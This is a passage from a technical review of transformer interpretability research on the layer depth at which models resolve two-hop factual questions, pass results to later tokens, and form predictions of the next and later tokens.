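The clearest evidence that models work in successive steps from earlier to later layers comes from questions that chain two facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon (the "bridge"), and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied such questions in six models. They excluded questions that a model could still answer with part of the text removed, for example when shortened to "The spouse of Imagine is".

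To see what a vector contained, the researchers copied it into another prompt that leads the model to name and describe what the vector represents. They looked for Lennon at the end of "Imagine" and for Ono at the last word of the question. The table shows the average layer at which each first became readable, in the cases where it did.

| Model | Layers | Bridge, when the answer was right | Bridge, when the answer was wrong | Answer, when right |
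|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

The bridge became readable 14% to 34% of the way up the layers, and the answer 38% to 51% of the way up. We would expect this order if the second lookup depends on the first, but the answer appears near the middle of the stack. These figures may be somewhat too low, because the copied vector passes through further layers in the other prompt, and those layers could complete an unfinished lookup. In the original prompt, the feed-forward steps first strongly promoted the predicted word much higher up, at 62% to 87% of the way on average.

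Biran and colleagues suggest that models fail when they identify the bridge too late. A transformer stores different knowledge in different layers, so by the time "Lennon" is available, the model may already have passed the layers that could supply his wife's name. The table supports this only modestly. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared in later layers when the answer was wrong, but the difference was large only in LLaMA 3 8B.

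In a stronger test, called *back-patching*, they took questions that a model got wrong even though it could recall both facts. They copied a vector from a higher layer into a lower layer at the same position and let the model continue, so the layers in between processed that vector. For 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position, this produced the right answer with at least one pair of layers.

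This shows that many failures can be corrected by feeding a late layer's result back into an earlier layer. However, a 32-layer model has about 500 possible pairs of layers, and a question counts as corrected if back-patching works for any of them. Some corrections may therefore be due to chance, so the figures are best read as an upper limit on what back-patching could achieve.

Other work supports the idea that late placement is a disadvantage. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the logit lens to show the same order. Strong evidence of the bridge appears by layer 5, and the answer gains probability after that. According to *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026), Yu and colleagues (2025) found that models answer such questions better when lower layers can attend to higher ones.

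Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, measured how early in the layers the bridge has to be available, such as the country in a question about the head of state of a person's country. Shi replaced the vector at the end of the phrase describing the country with the model's own vector for that country's name. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, doing this in layers 2 to 10 restored much of the benefit of naming the country outright, but doing it in late layers did not help.

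The model may nevertheless keep attending to the bridge through many layers. Shi blocked all attention to the bridge from a given layer upward, and found the lowest starting layer that still preserved at least 90% of the correct answers. This was layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, 26 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and 18 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, or 56% to 86% of the way up. This is some of the best evidence that plain retrieval can continue into the upper layers.

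Shi's main finding concerns facts learned through fine-tuning. After learning that a person is now a citizen of Japan, the model can state the fact but usually still fails to name that person's head of state. Fine-tuning teaches the model to output "Japan", but in the layers where the second lookup reads the country, the country's vector has barely moved toward "Japan". Replacing that vector with the right one roughly doubled accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B, from 21–28% to about 55%.

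So failure may have causes other than a late result. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) proposes that a model may represent an entity differently as an output than as an input. In small models trained on artificial facts, adding examples that map each bridge entity to itself helped the models chain facts in new combinations. This fix targets how the model represents the bridge entity and adds no layers.

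*Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It tests models on prompts that give three people's birth years, say that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and ask for the birth year of one of the second three. Both facts needed for the answer are in the prompt, so the model doesn't need stored knowledge from any particular layer. Even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Such a lookup requires only two layers in principle, and these models had far more, so their training had evidently not taught them to use those layers for it.

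### Do neighboring layers build on each other?

If upper layers only refine a prediction, each might do its work without needing much from the layer below. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how far layers depend on each other. Let $g_i(h)$ be what layer $i$ adds to a vector $h$. For two successive layers $i$ and $j$, the joint part of their computation is

$$U_{ij}(h)=g_j\big(h+g_i(h)\big)-g_j(h)$$

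The joint part is how much layer $i$ changes what layer $j$ adds. Suppose layer $j$ would add 4 to a number on its own but adds 7 after layer $i$ has run. The joint part is then 3, or 43% of what layer $j$ actually adds. For larger groups of layers, Kim and Lim subtract everything that smaller groups can explain.

In seven models, the joint part for pairs of neighboring layers grew from 30–43% at the start of training, or at the earliest available checkpoint, to 52–80% at the end. For groups of six, it grew from 2–7% to 37–140%. (It can exceed 100% because the parts may partly cancel out.) Deleting the joint part always did more harm than deleting a random vector of the same size. For groups of three in Pythia-6.9B, deleting the joint part multiplied perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 809, while deleting the random vector multiplied it by 2. The gap was much smaller in Amber-7B,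 where the factors were 1.8 and 1.05.

These layers clearly do more than make separate small adjustments. But in Pythia-410M, layers depended on one another mostly in the lower part of the stack, just above the first layers. This agrees with Csordás and colleagues' finding that upper layers build less on one another.

The upper layers still matter, even though they are less interdependent. Removing layers 27 and 28 of the 32-layer Amber-7B raised its perplexity from 11 to 56, whereas removing layers 4 and 5 raised it to 24. Kim and Lim compared only groups of adjacent layers, so they could have missed a late layer that depends on a distant early one. Their measure also doesn't distinguish between results fetched from earlier positions and results computed at the same position.

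### Passing results on to the next token

A result computed in a high layer can reach the lower layers of later positions only through the text that the model writes. Fan et al. and Tirosh et al. showed that removing this limit helps small models keep track of a changing situation. *The Temporal Residual* (Cai, Zhu and Arora, 2026) gives an existing language model, the 32-layer Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a similar path from high layers to lower layers at later positions.

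Alongside the usual residual stream $A$, each token gets another stream $B$, whose final value becomes the starting value for the next token after rescaling. Each attention or feed-forward step $f$ reads a mixture of the two streams and adds its result to both:

$$u=r_A A+r_B B,\qquad A\leftarrow A+f(u),\qquad B\leftarrow B+s_B f(u)$$

The weights $r_B$ and $s_B$ control how much each step reads from the carried stream and writes to it. Training adjusts them separately for each step. The weight $r_B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

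After further training on the same data, the model with the extra stream scored 7 and 13 percentage points higher than the ordinary one on two years of the AIME mathematics contest, and 5 points higher on another contest, AMC. It also wrote shorter solutions. The extra stream required about 2.9 times as much compute per training token. When the ordinary model received the same training compute, the advantage on these contests remained, but a smaller advantage on general benchmarks disappeared.

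Cai and colleagues also trained a version of the model with filler tokens in place of part of its reasoning. On grade-school math problems, it answered 21% correctly right away and 40% after a thousand filler tokens. The gain disappeared when they set the carried stream to zero, so the model was using the stream to continue its computation from one token to the next.

The learned weights show which layers produce results worth passing on. The read weights peaked at layer 15 and the write weights at layer 16, counting from zero. From layer 20 upward, the write weights fell from 1 to below 0.1 during training. The channel therefore carried results mainly from the middle of the stack, though it could have carried them from the top. When Cai and colleagues restricted the channel to layers 8 to 23, the model kept three quarters of the improvement in prediction error.

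This suggests that the usual loss from late placement is limited because little in the top third of the layers is useful to later tokens. Contest mathematics benefits from passing results back down to lower layers, but the most important results are already available halfway up the layers. The same may not hold for models that fetch earlier information in late layers, as Qwen 3 32B seems to do.

### Retrieving, combining and refining

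The balance between fetching and combining depends on the task. When recalling a capital, the models had finished retrieving by about two thirds of the way up the stack, and the remaining layers could work without the earlier tokens. Arithmetic and answering questions from a paragraph can require retrieval closer to the top, though mostly of material that lower layers have already prepared. Chained facts also require the model to combine results, and it can still be reading the answer to the first lookup, which it needs for the second, 86% of the way up.

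None of these late retrievals depends on text that came after the retrieved information. A probe or patching result 70% or 80% of the way up a causal model is therefore weak evidence of a late revision, unless plain retrieval in a matched case finishes clearly lower. A revision formed at that depth would also probably have little influence on the following words, because in the skipping test, later positions made little use of what the upper half of the layers wrote.

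## At what depth do predictions about text to come appear?

A causal model's prediction of the next token takes its final form in the last layers, because the model computes its output from the last layer's vector. Researchers have found predictions about text further ahead easiest to decode anywhere from the middle layers to the last, depending on what they looked for and how.

These predictions are about later text, so they can't show where a model revises its reading of earlier words. But someone who claims that "future context" appears in late layers may well mean these predictions, in which case the claim is partly true.

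### What the last layer is for

The last layer's vector at position $t$ has a single use. Apart from some rescaling, the model multiplies it by a matrix $W$ and turns the result into probabilities for the next token:

$$P(x_{t+1}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W h_t^{\,L}\big)$$

No later position can attend to $h_t^{\,L}$. Training therefore makes this vector encode the next token's probabilities and puts no pressure on it to encode anything else.

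A prediction about token $t+2$ can help at position $t+1$ only if position $t$ holds it in layer $L-1$ or lower. The lower the layer, the more layers can build on the prediction. In the last layer, it is useful only if it affects the choice of token $t+1$. For example, the choice of "an" in "an apple" depends on the word that follows.

Based on the architecture alone, we would expect predictions of the next token to appear in the top layers, and information about later tokens to appear only in lower layers unless it helps predict the next one. But this argument only concerns what training rewards, and information that is no longer needed can stay in the residual stream through the last layer if no layer removes it.

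### Past and future in a six-layer model

*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, an early comparison of training objectives, fits the first half of this argument. The researchers trained six-layer transformers with the same architecture, data and starting weights. One learned to predict the next word, another to fill in missing words, and a third to translate. The researchers then sorted the vectors for common tokens into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much information a vector's cluster gives about the input token and about the token the model should output.

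In the next-word model, information about the input token fell from layer to layer while information about the next token rose. The missing-word model's vectors first lost information about their own token as they took in context, then regained it in the top two layers. When the researchers swapped a token for a random one, the vectors lost information about the substitute and gained information about the original.

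The same study also looked separately at grammatical information about earlier and later text, using labels that describe what a word combines with on each side. In "The lawyer questioned the judge", the label for "questioned" calls for one noun phrase on the left and another on the right. The researchers gathered 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 words and checked whether occurrences with similar vectors shared the left or right part of their label. In the next-word model, agreement on the left part first rose with depth, then fell as agreement on the right part grew.

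This is still a clear picture of a causal model shifting from earlier text to upcoming text, but the models were tiny by current standards. Another limitation is that the similarity test measures which information dominates a vector, and a layer can keep other information in directions that hardly affect similarity. Lasri and colleagues found that a noun's number stayed perfectly readable in BERT's top layers, where BERT no longer needed it. So information about earlier text may become less prominent without disappearing. Later work used deeper models and followed the predictions for individual words.

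### When the guess about the next token settles

Much of this work uses the *tuned lens*, a refinement of the logit lens. Lower layers may hold information in a format that the model's output step can't use directly, so the tuned lens uses a separate linear translation for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to four models in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* and described a process of guessing and then refining. In the 32-layer Pythia-6.9B, the top guess after layer 1 was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time. These tokens made up only about a third of the model's final predictions, and later layers changed about 80% of the early guesses.

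These guesses may come from the lens rather than the model. If a vector contains no information about the next token, a trained lens does best by outputting overall token frequencies. Gupta and colleagues tested for this bias by training lenses in which the most common token contributed a thousandth as often as usual. That token still dominated the guesses from early layers, and they concluded that the guesses reflect what the vectors contain. Either way, the first layers have little specific information about the next token.

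Easy words seem to be predicted at earlier layers. Determiners such as "the" reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. Part of this gap is probably an artifact, because a lens that outputs "the" by default will be right at layer 5 whenever the answer is "the". Counting only the last time a word reached the top rank gave the same order, but that count would also include defaults that happened to be correct.

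In Pythia, the first token of a three-token answer, such as "New York City", emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token may be harder because the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer. The later tokens would be easier in any case, because "New" and "York" are already in the text when the model produces "City".

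Their best evidence comes from an experiment that doesn't use a lens. They took the vector at the answer position of a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and copied it into a multiple-choice question with the options A to D. When they copied it in lower layers, Pythia still answered with a letter, but above a fairly sharp transition it answered "positive" or "negative". The model had therefore determined the kind of answer well before the last layer, though the lens results suggest that it was still selecting among the options in later layers.

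Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, give a single number for how late a prediction forms. Let $s_i$ be the surprisal of the word that actually comes next, as read from layer $i$ of $L$. (Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the word's probability.) The *resolution depth* is the average depth at which the surprisal changes, with larger changes counting for more:

$$D=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L} v_i\,|s_i-s_{i-1}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}|s_i-s_{i-1}|},\qquad v_i=\frac{i-\tfrac12}{L}$$

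Suppose that in a four-layer model the surprisal goes from 10 at layer 0 to 6, 5, 3 and finally 2. The changes are 4, 1, 2 and 1, at depths of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, so $D$ is 0.375, which makes the prediction look early. But only 7 of the 8 units of change are complete after layer 3, so the model passes the 90% mark in its last layer, which is as late as possible.

Real models show the same split. Across ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models, the median resolution depth ranged from 0.38 to 0.50. But for 60% to 89% of words, depending on the model, the surprisal completed 90% of its change only in the top fifth of the layers. A next-token prediction therefore develops through the whole stack. The median varied little with the number of layers, from 0.41 in the 12-layer GPT-2 to 0.38 in the 48-layer one.

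Riccio and Maturo also found that function words were slightly more common among words with a high resolution depth than among those with a low one. They compared words with similar final surprisal, so the function words were about as hard to predict as the nouns and verbs. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the early appearance of determiners in Pythia. "The" was common in both groups.

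Resolution depth was developed to predict how long people spend on each word. In data on 81,957 words from eight collections, people read words with a greater resolution depth more slowly than equally surprising words with a lesser one. The effect was small: adding resolution depth improved the predictions only about 2% as much as adding surprisal did, and the improvement was inconsistent across collections. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people and models process text in a similar order.

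Both studies used the publicly released tuned lenses. Riccio and Maturo point out that the lens's developers have since described these as severely undertrained. The final prediction would probably be detectable in lower layers with better lenses, so these depths may be somewhat too high.

### Looking past the next token

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested whether a single vector contains information about tokens after the next one. They used the 28-layer GPT-J-6B and texts such as "Madison Square Garden is located in", which the model continues with "New York City". They took the vector at "in" from one layer and inserted it into the same layer at the end of an unrelated prompt. If the model then writes "New York City", the information must have come from that vector. Ordinary prompts worked poorly, so they trained an artificial prompt of ten vectors to make the model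 write the later tokens.

For the next token, this method worked best with vectors from the last layer. For the token after that, it worked best with vectors from layer 14, halfway up the model, where it matched the model's own prediction about 48% of the time. In this second test, the researchers supplied the token in between, such as "New" when testing for "York", so part of this success doesn't require looking ahead. A simple table of which token most often follows each token gets 20%.

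The method's accuracy also depends on GPT-J's confidence in its next token. When GPT-J gave that token a probability above 90%, the method correctly predicted the token after it 95% of the time, compared with 26% when the probability was below 30%. In all the test texts, GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly.

The halfway peak is partly a product of the method. If we insert a vector at layer 14, the position of "New" can attend to it from layer 15 upward, but if we insert it at layer 28, the last layer, no later position can attend to it. The method therefore can't detect any information about "York" that the last layer may contain. In a demonstration with the prompt "Marty McFly from", a vector from layer 25 produced "Back to the Future", while one from layer 28 produced "Back" but not the rest of the title. The experiment still shows how much information about later tokens is present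 at depths where later positions could use it.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, instead used a linear map, which Pal and colleagues had also tried. This method also works on the last layer, and here the forecasts were clearest near the top. Kim and Lee studied the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the sound of a word the model has not yet written. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, they trained a linear map from the vector from which the model predicts the article to the last-layer vector one position later, from which it predicts the following word. When the map started from a late layer, its five most likely words included the right one about 90% of the time.

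They then tested whether the forecast affects the choice of article. They found a direction in the vectors the models use for individual tokens that separates words starting with a vowel sound from other words. It correctly classified nearly all the words whose first letter doesn't match their first sound, such as "hour" and "university". They mapped this direction back to the position before the article and shifted the vector there along it. At the best layers, this switched the model's choice between "a" and "an" in 84% to 90% of cases.

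An 80-layer Llama model with 70 billion parameters behaved similarly. The forecast was clearest in the final layer, where the top five included the right word 82% of the time, compared with 45% before randomly chosen words. Steering worked only in the final layers, above those where the forecast first became readable, and switched 86% of the articles at layer 78. Kim and Lee examined only the upper half of this model, so they can't say how early the forecast begins.

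They also kept only examples where the model's top predictions for both the article and the next word matched the text, so the 90% figure applies to fairly predictable text. Intervening two layers from the top also leaves few layers for a predicted word to influence the choice of article, so some of the effect could come from changing the probabilities of "a" and "an" directly.

### Plans and lengths

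Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compressed groups of internal vectors into a small set of codes and measured, without probes, how much information the codes for one group share with those for another. In an eight-layer model trained on web text, they compared each layer's vectors for the prompt with the last-layer vectors from which the model chose the next two tokens. For both tokens, the prompt vectors from the last layers shared the most information.

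They describe this as agreeing with *Future Lens*, although that paper's main method peaked at mid-depth for later tokens. Their measure is also less specific to predictions, because two last-layer vectors from neighboring positions may share a lot, such as topic or format, without one containing a prediction of the other's token.

Their other experiments show that how far ahead a model looks depends on the task. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the information that the prompt's vectors shared with later choices fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. It didn't fall this way on a path-finding task, where the prompt lists the links between numbered points and the model has to write a route from point 1 to point 2, such as "1 11 8 2". For short routes, the prompt's vectors contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as if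 the model had worked backward from the goal. They also contained more information about a correct route the model didn't choose than about a decoy. These measurements pooled the layers, so they don't show at what depth the plan appears.

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens a model has yet to write. Before Llama 3.1 8B began answering grade-school math problems, the probe's predictions were off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for always guessing the median. Predictions based on simple features of the prompt, such as its length and vocabulary, achieved about half of this improvement, so the probe may partly be relying on signs of how hard the question is.

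The comparison of single layers covered only Qwen3-4B. The error was high in the early layers, fell mostly in the middle third and then leveled off. The information was therefore largely present by mid-depth and still readable at the top.

The estimate also changes as the model writes. Qwen often starts to correct itself with the word "Wait", and at that word the predicted remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average, compared with almost no change at similar positions elsewhere. But "Wait" tends to come before long continuations, so the probe might only be responding to that word. Pushing Llama's vectors along the probe's direction at layer 24 of 32 made answers longer or shorter. Merzouk and colleagues did not try a random direction for comparison, and they point out that the model may not normally use the estimate.

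### Why some forecasts peak halfway and others at the top

| Forecast | Model | Method | Where it is clearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | GPT-J-6B | Insert the vector into another prompt | Last layer |
| Token after next | GPT-J-6B | Insert the vector into another prompt | Layer 14 of 28 |
| Word after "a" or "an" | Four models, 1 to 70 billion parameters | Linear map to the next position's last layer | Late layers |
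| Vectors behind the next two choices | Eight-layer model | Shared information between codes | Last layers |
| Remaining length | Qwen3-4B | Linear probe | Improves through the middle third, then level |

Differences in method explain a good part of the disagreement. Inserting a vector into another prompt favors layers that leave room for further processing, and it can't work for later tokens at the top layer. The methods in the third and fourth rows use last-layer vectors as their target, which favors layers whose format is already close to the last layer's. Pal and colleagues tried both insertion and linear maps on GPT-J with the same test texts. The linear maps at layer 14 correctly predicted the token after next only about half as often as insertion into a trained prompt did, so much of the information at that depth is in a form that a linear map misses.

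The depth at which a prediction appears also depends on its target. An exact word emerges in late layers, since the model has to narrow thousands of candidates down to one. The length of an answer depends on broad features of the question, such as how many steps it needs, which a model can estimate once it has gathered the relevant context. Such an estimate can also help with many later choices, including when to stop, so there is no reason to expect it to appear only in the last layers or to disappear once it has formed.

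How far ahead a token lies seems to matter less than whether it affects the next one. "York" is two tokens away when GPT-J is about to write "New", as "apple" is when a model is about to write "an". But the model needs some information about "apple" to choose "an" over "a", which may be why the forecast in the 70-billion-parameter Llama was so much clearer before articles than before random words. However, the two sets of examples also differ in the kinds of words that follow.

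### Preparation or by-product?

A model's activations can contain information about later tokens even if the model didn't compute it for later use. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for such information. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something at one position that doesn't help with the prediction there but helps at later positions. With *breadcrumbs*, the computation that best serves the current prediction also happens to help with later ones. For example, if a model predicts "New" because it has identified New York City, the same information helps it predict "York" next.

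Ordinary training can produce both. Let $\ell_j$ be the prediction error at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the model's weights as used at position $i$. The adjustment that training makes to the weights combines the effects of every position on itself and on all later ones:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $j>i$ reward a position for helping later positions. Wu and colleagues removed these terms, a method they call *myopic* training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier text, so if it performs much worse than an ordinary model, the ordinary model must benefit from preparing information for later positions.

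They first designed a task that calls for computing values before they are needed. At every step, a two-layer model receives a random number $x$ and a switch. It should output $x$ if the switch is off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers if the switch is on. Computing $\sin(10x)$ for the current number never helps with the current output, but computing all ten sines when the switch comes on is too much for a single small layer. The table shows the model's error; always answering zero gives an error of 1.26.

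| How often the switch is on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

Ordinary models learned the task, while myopic ones barely did. Probes found the sine of the current number after layer 1 of the ordinary models, as we would expect if they compute it in advance. When the switch is on only 1% of the time, there is a 90% chance ($0.99^{10}$) that the model will never need a given sine, but it still learned to compute the sines.

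The sine must appear in the lower of the two layers, because later positions can't access the upper layer's output. Preparation for later tokens is therefore the only forward-looking computation that the architecture keeps out of the last layer.

In ordinary text, preparation seems to matter much less, at least in small models. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch both ways. The ordinary model reached a prediction error of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, while a version that could not use earlier positions at all reached 5.33, so the myopic model kept 94% of the benefit of context. Preparing for later tokens also barely worsened the ordinary model's prediction of the next one. A second model used the ordinary model's internal states for earlier positions but was trained at each position only to predict the next token. Its error was 3.26, only 0.02 lower.

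Most of what GPT-2 leaves for later positions therefore seems to be breadcrumbs, information that helps predict the next token and also happens to be useful later. The forecasts before "a" and "an" may be breadcrumbs too, since a model needs them to choose the article. So may the plans in the path-finding task, since a model can only guess the first step of a route until it has found the rest. Even an impressive forecast is therefore weak evidence that a model predicts the next token less accurately in order to prepare for later ones.

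This conclusion may not hold for large models. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, myopic training worsened predictions more as model size grew. Some of that effect may come from the switch in training method, because these models had ordinary training first. The texts were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little later text to prepare for. No one has run a comparable experiment on today's leading models, which are far larger and write far longer texts.

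### If "future context" means text not yet read

On this reading, the late-layer expectation is right about the next token, in that the prediction is clearest and most complete in the top layers. This is more because the model produces its output there than because looking ahead is especially difficult. Late layers hold whatever the model is about to output, which in a causal model is the next token. The missing-word model in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* could read the words on both sides, and its top layers rebuilt the token at the current position.

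Predictions about text beyond the next word do not generally appear late. The remaining length of a response is largely readable by mid-depth, and so are the beliefs about a hidden state from which a model could derive predictions at any distance. Anything a model prepares for later positions has to be below the top layer, and in Llama 3.1 later positions made little use of what the upper half of the layers wrote. The late forecasts of the word after "a" or "an" are an exception. The architecture allows them because that word helps decide which article comes next.

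The result for the next token doesn't carry over to quantities about earlier text either. When a logit-lens chart shows the right answer emerging near the top layer, that doesn't imply that a corrected reading of "the deer" would emerge there too. The chart tracks the model's output, and the model doesn't have to output the role of "the deer" at "ran". Later words may need that role as an intermediate result, which is a reason for it to form in lower layers.
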